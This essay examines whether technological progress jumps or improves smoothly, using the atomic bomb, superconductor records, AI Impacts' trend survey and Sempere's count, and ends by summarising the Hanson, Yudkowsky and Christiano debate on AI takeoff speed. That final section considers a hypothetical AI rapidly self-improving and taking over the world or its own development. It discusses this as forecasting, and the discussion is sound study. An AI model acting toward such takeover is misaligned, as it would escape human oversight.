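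The writer Gwern Branwen objected in a comment on the essay that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Poor-quality plutonium can make a bomb blow itself apart too early, and the Davy Crockett, an American nuclear weapon of the 1960s, had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, so the threshold did not determine the size of the explosion. But the Davy Crockett's projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so it was still nearly 300 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. Designers also had little reason to make a weak bomb first, because the material was scarce and expensive.

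The argument that the bomb was less abrupt is based on other metrics, mainly spending and the amount of fissile material. Government support for fission research began with $1,500 from the US Navy in 1939 and grew to about $300,000 in contracts between autumn 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, cost nearly $2 billion, about 90% of which went on building factories and producing fissile material.

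Plutonium accumulated over more than a year. The Oak Ridge pile yielded 1.5 milligrams in December 1943 and tens of grams a month by mid-1944. By January 1945 it had produced just over 320 grams in total, and the Hanford piles were taking over production. The Fat Man bomb needed about six kilograms. A chart of the plutonium in storage would show rapid but continuous growth, even though there was no nuclear explosion until July 1945.

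Both descriptions are accurate, but the investment explains when the bomb arrived better than it explains why the bomb was so much more powerful than earlier ones. With a tenth of the money, the project would probably have taken much longer, and the first bomb would still have been far more powerful than the same weight of TNT. The stock of plutonium had no military effect until there was enough for a weapon. People inside the project had time to plan during the slow preparation, but armies did not receive a series of slightly better bombs along the way.

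How sudden the bomb seemed depended on who had access to the plans. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that bombs could be available in three or four years. Hiroshima was bombed three years and nine months later. The committee's cost estimate, $80 million to $130 million, was much less accurate. President Roosevelt had restricted discussion of atomic policy to a handful of officials, so almost nobody else could have made such a forecast. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing.

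## High-temperature superconductors and the records of 1986 to 1988

The atomic bomb surprised most people because governments kept it secret. In 1987 a jump in superconductivity surprised most of the specialists too.

A superconductor is a material that carries electricity with no resistance when it is colder than a certain temperature, called its critical temperature. A current in a closed superconducting loop can flow indefinitely without a battery. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury cooled to 4.2 kelvins (K). The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, −273 °C, and water freezes at 273 K.

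The usual measure of progress is the highest critical temperature of any known material. It matters because it determines which coolants will work. Liquid helium, which boils at about 4 K, is expensive. Liquid nitrogen is cheap but boils at 77 K, so physicists had long hoped to find a material with a critical temperature above that.

| Year | Material | Record at ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
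| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K |
| 1973 | Niobium and germanium | 23.2 K |
| 1986 | Lanthanum-barium-copper oxide | 35 K |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium-copper oxide | 93 K |
| 1988 | Later copper oxides | about 125 K |
| 1993 | Mercury-barium-calcium-copper oxide | 133 K |
| 2026 | The same compound, squeezed and released | 151 K |

### The supposed limit at 30 K

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in metals. An electron moving through a crystal pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly inwards, and this distortion attracts a second electron. The two form a pair, and the pairs move without resistance. In its simplest form, their theory (BCS) gives:

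Critical temperature = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ)

Θ is a temperature that is higher for crystals whose atoms vibrate faster, and λ is the strength of the attraction. If Θ is 300 K, a λ of 0.3 gives a critical temperature of 12 K and a λ of 0.4 gives 28 K.

The 30 K limit came from further arguments about real crystals, not from this formula. In 1972 Philip Anderson and Marvin Cohen argued that vibrations could not raise the critical temperature indefinitely. Anderson explained why in *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, an April 1987 report in Physics Today. Faster vibrations weaken the attraction, and an attraction strong enough for 90 K would trap the electrons in the distortions they create.

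It is unclear how firmly physicists believed in the limit. Paul Chu, a physicist at the University of Houston, recalled that most of the field thought superconductivity above 30 K was impossible because the crystal would become unstable. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2020) puts the theoretical limit at about 39 K, and Physics Today found that theorists disagreed about whether there was one. The lack of progress after 1973 probably discouraged people as much as theory did.

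### A ceramic at 35 K

Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz, at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, began looking for superconductors among metal oxides in 1983. The University of Zurich notes that the idea seemed far-fetched because these ceramics conduct poorly at normal temperatures. They kept the project confidential.

They had some reason for hope. In the 1970s, other researchers had found two oxides that superconducted at about 13 K, surprisingly high for materials with so few free electrons. Müller also knew that certain metal atoms distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them, and he expected the distortion to strengthen the attraction between electrons.

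Bednorz and Müller's Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), describes more than two years of failure with oxides of lanthanum and nickel. Then, in late 1985, Bednorz read an article by three French chemists, Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau, about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that conducted like a metal. The French group was interested in catalysts and had not cooled the material nearly enough to detect superconductivity. They would have found none anyway, because their method of preparation did not produce the right crystal structure. Bednorz tried to make the same compound by a different method and instead got a mixture, which luckily contained another compound that was the superconductor.

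In January 1986, Bednorz and Müller had a sample whose resistance fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, they had samples in which the drop began at 35 K. They knew of many earlier claims that nobody could reproduce, so they put "possible" in the title of their paper, which appeared in September. That autumn they confirmed the result by showing that the material expelled a magnetic field, as superconductors do.

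35 K is a generous figure, since it is the temperature at which the resistance began to fall steeply. The resistance reached zero only at around 10 K, according to Europhysics News (1988). Judged by the temperature at which a material loses all its resistance, the first samples did not beat the record from 1973.

### Four laboratories in four weeks

In early December 1986, physicists from the University of Tokyo told a meeting in Boston that they had confirmed the Zurich result. In *High-Temperature Superconductivity* (1991), John Rowell, a physicist who worked on the new materials, describes this as the moment many in the field remember. By the end of the month, groups in Tokyo, in Beijing and at Bell Labs had independently replaced the barium with strontium and reached about 40 K.

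Chu's group in Houston put the barium compound under pressure and saw signs of superconductivity at 52 K. If pushing the atoms closer together helped, replacing lanthanum with a smaller atom might have the same effect without pressure. Yttrium was an obvious candidate because it is smaller and has the same charge.

Maw-Kuen Wu, a former student of Chu's, was working with him from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. On 29 January 1987, Wu and his students Jim Ashburn and C. J. Torng found that an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper superconducted at about 93 K. Riordon's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* gives the date as 27 January, but a letter in The Scientist (1988) and a plaque at the site give the 29th. The letter also complained that the press had credited Chu with a discovery made in Huntsville.

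Ashburn chose the ingredients by matching the sizes and charges of the atoms, but he was also lucky. According to the American Ceramic Society's *Historic January 1987 YBCO superconductors discovered and Super Bowl XXI*, his usual furnace was unavailable, so he used another that could not go above 1,000 °C. The compound melts and separates at higher temperatures.

The team announced the result on 16 February but, on the advice of a patent attorney, kept the ingredients secret until their paper appeared on 2 March. On 25 February the *People's Daily* reported that physicists in China had reached similar temperatures with yttrium, barium and copper. In the nine days between the announcement and that report, rivals elsewhere could know that 90 K was possible but not how to reach it.

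| Group | Date in 1987 | Days after Huntsville | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntsville and Houston | 29 January | 0 | The Zurich work and their own pressure tests |
| Zhao Zhongxian, Beijing | 19 February | 21 | Possibly the American announcement, but not the ingredients |
| Kagoshima, Tokyo | announced 21 February | 23 | Unclear, as he did not disclose his material |
| Bellcore, New Jersey | 25 February | 27 | The ingredients, from the Chinese report |

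Zhao's group has a good claim to have made the discovery independently. It had seen a sign of superconductivity at 70 K in a barium-lanthanum compound and suspected that impurities were responsible. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024), the group then spent more than a month deliberately adding impurities, so its search began well before the American announcement. The Academy runs Zhao's institute, so it is not a neutral source, but the dates support its account.

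Bellcore, the research laboratory of the American regional telephone companies, came closest to being first. Its researchers had made five samples containing yttrium and barium on 3 January, almost four weeks before the Huntsville test. X-rays showed that the samples were mixtures, and magnetic measurements suggested that the material was not a superconductor. After hearing the news from China, they measured the samples' resistance and found that two superconducted at 91 K.

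A second group in Tokyo, under Shoji Tanaka, also succeeded only after hearing about the Chinese work. So there were probably two, and possibly three, independent discoveries of the 90 K compound. The other laboratories that soon reported the same temperature were repeating a known result or extending it to related compounds.

All these groups started from Bednorz and Müller's paper. As with fission, if one group had not done its follow-up work, another probably would have, but nobody is known to have made the original discovery independently. Chemists in Bordeaux had studied layered copper oxides as possible catalysts as early as 1973, so this kind of material was available for more than a decade before anyone recognised that it could superconduct at high temperatures.

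Chu (2007), in *High Tc*, calls discovery "an inevitable product of each development stage of scientific knowledge". This fits the yttrium compound better than the Zurich one. But Chu says he and the physicist Bernd Matthias had agreed by 1980 that the future lay in oxides of this type, and his group was already working on one without copper, so someone would probably have tried copper eventually.

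Samples were cheap to make, which also explains why so many laboratories took part. Researchers could make one by mixing powders, heating them, pressing them into pellets and heating them again.

### The size of the jump

From 1911 to 1973 the record rose from 4.2 K to 23.2 K, or by 0.306 K a year. At that rate it would have reached 27.2 K in 1986, when Bednorz and Müller reported 35 K:

(35 − 27.2) ÷ 0.306 = about 26 years

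Including their result raises the average rate since 1911 to 0.41 K a year, so the expected record for 1987 is 35.4 K. The yttrium compound reached 93 K:

(93 − 35.4) ÷ 0.41 = 140 years

These figures match those in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. AI Impacts counts the 1987 advance among the large, clear jumps in its survey. The 140-year figure may be too low. The two discoveries were only a year apart, and the second followed directly from the first, so it is reasonable to treat them as one event. The yttrium compound was then 214 years ahead of the trend up to 1973.

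A steady-percentage trend through the same two points gives a jump of only 36 years. But that trend puts the 1941 record at about 10 K, when it was actually 16 K. A straight line gives 13 K, which is closer.

The record therefore jumped by the equivalent of more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, even though several groups were within weeks of the same compound. If the Huntsville group had failed, the Beijing group would probably have produced the same jump three weeks later. The number of groups depended on how many had read the Zurich paper and had a furnace, but the size of the jump depended on the yttrium compound's properties, so counting rival discoverers doesn't show whether a technology improved smoothly.

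The American Physical Society's meeting in March 1987 gives some idea of how fast this happened. Physicists had submitted 3,080 abstracts, and only one was about the Zurich material. But the organisers added a late session on the new oxides, and more than a thousand people crowded in to hear about superconductivity above 90 K, in a session that ran until after three in the morning.

Progress continued quickly for a few years. In January 1988 Hiroshi Maeda in Tsukuba, Japan, had a bismuth compound that superconducted at up to 105 K, and Chu's group reported 120 K in a similar one. This was another near-duplicate discovery. Physics Today reported in 1988 that Du Pont and Bell Labs had both worked on related bismuth compounds and given up. Chu said his bismuth work had begun the previous May and did not draw on earlier French reports.

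AI Impacts calculates that the record rose by 5.7 K a year after 1986, and Grace sees the case as a new rate of progress more than a single leap. At ordinary pressure, though, the fast progress ended in 1993, when the record reached 133 K. The record then did not rise for more than thirty years, so extrapolations from the late 1980s would have been badly wrong. In 1987 several groups saw sharp drops in resistance near 240 K, and Chu thought superconductivity at that temperature might come soon if the same luck held, but nobody has confirmed it at ordinary pressure.

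### Records and practical use since 1993

The present record at ordinary pressure dates from March 2026 and belongs to a team that includes Chu. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) describes squeezing the 1993 mercury compound, which raises its critical temperature, and then releasing the pressure suddenly at 4.2 K. Some of the increase remained, and the best sample began to superconduct at 151 K. The samples were only about a tenth of a millimetre across. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the altered material stays stable for at least three days at 77 K. Warming a sample to room temperature undid part of the gain.

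Records are much higher for materials kept under high pressure. In 2019, a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen superconducted at up to 260 K, at nearly two million times atmospheric pressure. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) reports that adding scandium raised this to 298 K, the temperature of a warm room. By this measure, progress since 1993 has been rapid, but a superconductor that needs such pressure is no use for a power line.

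In 1987, industry expected quick results. Gwynne reports in *Superconductivity Surge Mobilizes Lab Chiefs* that more than 15 companies contacted Chu about investing in his work. Bertram Batlogg of Bell Labs predicted that "we will be living in a different world ten years from now".

But a high critical temperature was not enough for a magnet or power cable, whose material must also carry a large current, often in a strong magnetic field, without losing its superconductivity. The early yttrium samples carried about 1,100 amperes per square centimetre at 77 K, too little for most magnets. Even with older superconductors, engineers ran magnets well below the critical temperature. Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, designed its magnets for 4.6 K because colder material carries more current and tolerates more stray heat.

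The copper oxides are also brittle, and current passes poorly between crystal grains that point in different directions. Manufacturers needed years to learn how to make long, flexible tapes with well-aligned grains. In 2008, 21 years after the Huntsville discovery, a utility on Long Island, New York, began using a 600-metre superconducting cable in its transmission grid. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large magnet, made from such tape and intended for fusion reactors, at 20 teslas.

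Many everyday applications still use the older superconductors. *AI accelerates search for higher temperature superconductors*, a 2026 article in Chemical Processing, notes that the superconducting wires in hospital MRI scanners sit in liquid helium.

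## A survey of technology trends that looked for jumps

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched 38 trends for jumps, including the superconductor record. The trends covered about 21 areas of technology, including ships, bridges, explosives and the treatment of syphilis. The researchers wanted to know how often progress is abrupt, as a starting point for judging whether progress in AI will be abrupt.

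### How the researchers chose and measured trends

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. It says some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, some from people hoping for a cash reward, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers then looked for historical data and set aside many suggestions because they found none.

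The survey estimated past progress from the average yearly gain between two earlier data points, rather than by fitting a line through all of them. It assumed a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. It counted an advance as a jump if it was at least ten years ahead of the trend, and as a "large" one if it was at least a hundred years ahead.

Not every large jump was robust, meaning a clear break with an established trend. A balloon that rose 4,000 metres in 1784, for example, was 1,032 years ahead by the formula, but it is not counted as robust, presumably because earlier records of how high people had sent things are so poor.

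The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so their results can't show how common jumps are in technology generally. The rates below are at most upper limits for similar trends, and rough ones, because the researchers checked some trends for only part of their history.

### Ten large, robust jumps

The survey found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, because one event can affect several trends.

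| Event | Year | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 |
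| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor | 1987 | Highest critical temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had roughly a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or 10% per century.

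That average gives a short trend as much weight as a long one. Suppose one trend has a jump in 100 years of data and another has a jump in 3,900 years. Their yearly rates are 1% and 0.026%, which average about 0.5%, but pooling their years gives two jumps in 4,000 years, or 0.05%. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all its trends, its rate fell from 0.1% to about 0.02%. The pooled rate depends heavily on trends with thousands of years of poor early data.

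Large, robust jumps also accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend. This is much higher than the yearly rate because jumps are rare but large. The yearly rate is useful for estimating whether a jump will happen in the next decade, while the 14% is more useful for estimating whether a metric will pass a particular level in a jump or gradually. Superconductors, for instance, passed the boiling point of liquid nitrogen in a jump.

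Most of the jumps were in product features that are desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The survey included 16 trends of this kind, and they had 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends measured something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and they had two jumps, neither large.

One likely reason is that a builder can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles high, while the previous record was about one mile. It had a small payload and poor accuracy, and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Six trends are too few to prove that performance improves smoothly, but a jump in one feature is weak evidence that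 a technology suddenly became much more useful.

### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

In June 1919 the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner.

Shipping companies had competed for the Atlantic speed record since the 1830s, so the earlier trend is unusually well documented. The record rose from 8.03 knots in 1838 to 26.06 knots in 1909, or by 0.254 knots a year. At that rate it would have reached 28.6 knots in 1919:

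(106 − 28.6) ÷ 0.254 = about 305 years

AI Impacts gives 351 years, which implies a slightly slower past trend. A straight line fits the liner speed records between 1838 and 1909 better than steady percentage growth does. With steady percentage growth, the jump would be only about 75 years.

Aeroplanes had been faster than liners for years before 1919, but until then they could not fly far enough to cross the ocean.

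| Date | Fastest aeroplane (mph) | Longest flight (miles) | Fastest liner (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 38 | 24 | 27 |
| 1909 | 48 | 146 | 30 |
| 1912 | 108 | 628 | 30 |
| 1914 | 135 | 1,181 | 30 |
| June 1919 | 163 | 1,884 | 30 |

The shortest practical route across the Atlantic was about 1,600 miles. Until aeroplanes could fly that far, their speed had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing. Once they could, sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed showed up in the record at once.

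Neither flight speed nor flight distance jumped above its trend in 1919. In *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. The distance record rose by about 132 miles a year from 1905 to 1914. At that rate it would have reached about 1,840 miles by June 1919, very close to the distance Alcock and Brown flew.

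The size of the jump therefore depended on how long aeroplanes took to gain the necessary range. Grace notes that the Wrights' first machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Even this overstates its lead, because it compares the aeroplane's top speed with the liners' average speed over a whole voyage.

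The war probably made the jump a little larger. The *Daily Mail* suspended its large prize for the crossing during the war, while aircraft kept getting faster.

The flight also changed ordinary travel much less than the speed record suggests. The metric is the fastest speed at which anyone could have crossed, so a single flight by two men in a bomber raised it. Passengers kept taking ships, and liners kept breaking each other's speed records until 1952.

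### The intercontinental missile

The same pattern occurred in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots. The previous jump AI Impacts found was in 1945, when a Lockheed Constellation airliner crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots. Jet aircraft had made faster crossings by 1957, but they were still much slower than the missile. Traveling from Moscow to New York takes about 14 hours at the Constellation's speed and 24 minutes at the missile's.

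For aeroplanes, speed and range could improve separately. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone and can go far only by going fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and assume that the missile leaves the ground at the best angle (45°), the rule is:

Range = speed² ÷ g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A range of 1,600 miles (2,575 kilometres) requires a speed of about 5,000 metres per second. That is nearly 9,800 knots along the missile's path, or about 6,900 knots horizontally.

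Any missile of this type that could cross the Atlantic would therefore have been far faster than any aeroplane of the time. AI Impacts is unsure of the R-7's exact speed, but a missile less than a century ahead of the trend would have travelled horizontally at less than 2,314 knots, and so would have come down within 300 kilometres.

Grace argues that someone watching the trends could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and physics gave the speed a rocket would need to reach another continent. But she is arguing with hindsight and cites no one who forecast the jump this way. A forecaster would have had to follow rockets while they were still useless for the purpose, and know which distance mattered.

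### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Some of the best-known inventions in the survey did not produce a robust jump. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, famous for transforming the American cotton industry, was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person per day, but the data are too unreliable to count this as a robust jump. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, perhaps only because records of other early machines are missing.

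American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued on the same path afterwards. People kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. The steepest fall in deaths began slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. On a brief reading of the medical literature, Grace concludes that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug in patients who took it. But it was far less unpleasant, so more patients would have completed treatment. The previous drug was a great improvement on mercury, which doctors had still been using shortly before. Doctors had also begun treating patients by deliberately infecting them with malaria.

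For printing, AI Impacts counted the books that Western Europe produced in each period. After the invention of the printing press, output was ahead of the trend, but by about as much as in some nearby centuries. The effect on the growth rate was clearer, as the doubling time of output fell from 104 years to 43. The price of books also fell sharply, but an earlier fall, apparently due to paper replacing parchment, had been about as large.

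Some of these results are better evidence of smooth progress than others. Penicillin is the best case, because American syphilis deaths were recorded regularly. The book data have only one point every fifty or a hundred years, so they cannot show whether output rose gradually or in a single decade. A jump may have occurred even if researchers find no robust one in data this sparse.

### Jumps and changes of slope

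Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of them, a sharp change came at the same time as a jump. That is 14 of the 20 trends that had a jump of any kind, whereas at most one of the 18 trends without a jump had a sharp change. Grace concludes that someone who sees a jump should think further fast progress is much more likely.

Artificial light is one example. The intensity of the brightest sources grew by about half a percent a year until 1943, when a flash from an explosion in argon gas put the record about a thousand years ahead of that trend. Over the next 65 years, the record grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers.

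The height of the tallest human structure also kept rising quickly for a while after a jump. The record had taken about seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser then raised it to 62.5 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres, which nobody exceeded for nearly four thousand years.

Part of the link comes from the method, because the researchers waited for two fast advances before adopting a faster trend. The first advances of any sharp acceleration would therefore often count as jumps, even if the faster progress was steady. Grace describes the finding as a quick observation that needs checking.

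The land speed record, by contrast, accelerated without a jump on the survey's main measure. It had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour per year, and around the time jet-propelled cars arrived it began rising by 164 miles an hour per year. But the fast records came so close together that none was ten years earlier than expected from the average rate since the first record.

### How much depends on the curve and the metric

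The *Great Eastern* was an iron steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed to carry passengers to the Far East. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Demand on that route was too low, so it sailed the Atlantic instead and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable.

*Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) finds that the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, assuming tonnage had been growing exponentially. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the largest ships of the Royal Navy. This is a reasonable substitute, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of any kind was only about 4% bigger than the navy's largest.

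But the navy's ships had been growing faster than that. A hyperbola fits them better:

Tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constants c and d set the curve's height and the date when it becomes infinite, about 1869. On this curve, tonnage doubles each time the number of years left until 1869 falls to an eighth of what it was. If the curve is matched to the navy's 2,530-ton ship of 1804, it predicts about 4,900 tons in 1860 and 8,100 in 1867. The navy's largest ships in those years were 6,039 and 8,946 tons.

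The *Great Eastern*, which Brunel launched in 1858, had a tonnage of 22,990. The curve rises to infinity in 1869 and reaches that tonnage only about a month before, so the ship was 11 years early. By this measure, even a much larger ship launched in 1858 would have been only about 11 years early.

The hyperbola fits the past well but could not have continued, and by several measures nobody built a larger ship for more than forty years. The exponential curve is more believable as a long-run forecast but does not fit the acceleration before 1858. Neither figure is obviously right. The ship was extraordinary for its time, but the claim that it was four centuries early depends on the choice of curve.

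In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere separately examined the length of the *Great Eastern*. It was not quite twice as long as earlier passenger ships, and a longer one did not appear until 1899, so he calls it a jump of about 40 years.

He also studied the record time for travelling around the world. By 1870, liners and trains had put the record 740 years ahead of the earlier trend if progress is measured in days saved, or 1,986 years ahead if each halving of the time counts as equal progress. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth was one year ahead by the first measure and 27.5 years ahead by the second.

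A change in the metric can remove a jump. AI Impacts measured the time to send a 140-character message across the Atlantic and found that the first telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years. The fastest ships took about nine days to cross, while the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At the cable's rate, a 140-character message, or about 25 words, would have taken about four hours. But a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words, so AI Impacts would have found no jump if it had chosen a 2,000-word letter.

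A jump of a given number of years is also harder to achieve when a technology is improving quickly. If a metric doubles every year, an advance must be about a thousand times the expected value to be ten years ahead, and about 10³⁰ times to be a hundred years ahead. A survey that looks for hundred-year jumps will therefore find few in such fields, no matter how abrupt progress seems to the people involved.

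The researchers were not historians, and they took many figures from Wikipedia, often without checking them thoroughly. They found records from before about 1700 or 1800 vague and contradictory. They sometimes asked specialists to check their findings but did not hire them to do the research. Grace expects many details to be wrong, but would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events.

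### Sempere's count of fifty technologies

Sempere later tried to avoid choosing trends because they looked jumpy. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that progress had been discontinuous for 19, might have been for 13 and probably had not been for 18.

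He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the list. They include aviation, nuclear weapons, printing, radar and the transistor. He put the steam engine in a middle group and the telephone among the technologies that probably had no jump.

This sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but the measurements are weaker. Sempere did not require numerical data, so he could include technologies that AI Impacts had to leave out. However, he had no fixed test for a jump, and he admits that his interest in the subject may have led him to see too many jumps. The list also favours technologies important enough to have an article.

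To compare his result with AI Impacts', Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%. He thinks that requiring robustness excludes real jumps for which the data are poor, such as the one in printing.

He also estimated the yearly chance of a big jump. For the 11 technologies other than printing, he counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, until its first big jump. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year, but this applies only to technologies that have a jump at some point. He expects about a tenth of technologies to have a large, robust jump, so his overall rate is about 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' average, but the match is weak support for either figure because it depends on his guess of a third.

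For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and about 2% a year if AI is a technology that has one. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, while AI Impacts had measured how many strong candidates pass a closer test. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies on his list, including seven that he considered plausible big jumps, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If three-sevenths of his 12 big jumps passed the same test, that would be about five technologies, or 10% of the list, which is close to his own figure of 8%.

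The researcher also warned that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. Robotics, for example, includes many technologies, so at least one could easily have a jump even if jumps are rare. The chance of a jump in a single narrow technology could be much lower than 8% or 10%. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to settle the rate. When he split his list into broad and narrow categories, 24% of each had a big jump.

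Another reader thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging AI risk. The reader argued that anyone who searches the archives long enough can find a smooth graph behind almost any event, including the Industrial Revolution or a pandemic. The reader thought it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups of people, such as the Japanese or the Aztecs when large European ships arrived.

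This is a good objection to using any smooth metric as proof that people had warning. It is less damaging to Sempere's count, because a series of small improvements was not enough for him to rule out a jump. Radar, for example, improved over several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a big jump because progress was so fast that German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it.

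## How flight and the nuclear pile are used in the debate about AI takeoff

AI Impacts and Sempere counted jumps across dozens of technologies. The two sides in the best-known argument about AI takeoff relied more on a few striking cases, including the Wrights' aeroplane and the Chicago pile, and disagreed about whether these were typical of invention.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The argument began in late 2008 as a series of blog posts by the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called going "foom". They debated the question again in person in 2011.

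Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 overview of the debate, explains that Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines led to railways, but nobody can name the day industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had roughly human-like AI, it would far surpass people through more computing power and its own work on AI, within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting.

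Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. This counts against that prediction but not against gradualism, because he could be wrong about which technology comes first and still be right about how smoothly it improves.

### Christiano's case for gradual change

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a new case for gradualism. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of very powerful AI would also affect economic growth and military strength almost as much, so the world would already be changing fast by the time the most powerful AI arrived.

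Christiano expected investors to make progress smoother. If a certain sum would pay for an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have spent half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. One team can find a large gain in a field that few people have searched, but after many well-funded teams have searched it, the easy gains are gone and further progress takes a lot of work.

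He expected spending on AI to reach trillions of dollars before AI became powerful enough to take over its own development. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano also proposed a test. He predicted that world output would double over some period of four years before it first doubled within one year. To convert a doubling time of n years into a growth rate:

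Yearly growth = 2^(1/n) − 1

| Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

If annual growth is 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and then 100%, output multiplies by 2.4 in the first four years, so Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. If growth is instead 3% in each of the first four years and then 100%, output rises by only 13% before the year in which it doubles, and he would call the takeoff fast.

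Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his argument. He put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, at about 30%. He had believed that such a takeoff would be unprecedented, but a reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents in one long series of output estimates. Around the time farming spread, output had twice doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the point, though he suspected that better figures would show those accelerations to be more gradual. The early figures are little more than population estimates, with output per person assumed to be constant.

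### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section, then argued with Christiano in an online chat. He agreed that inventions have forerunners but denied that these have a proportionate share of the effect. He wrote that the Chicago pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and that the Wrights built prototypes, but not ones "that flew but 80% slower".

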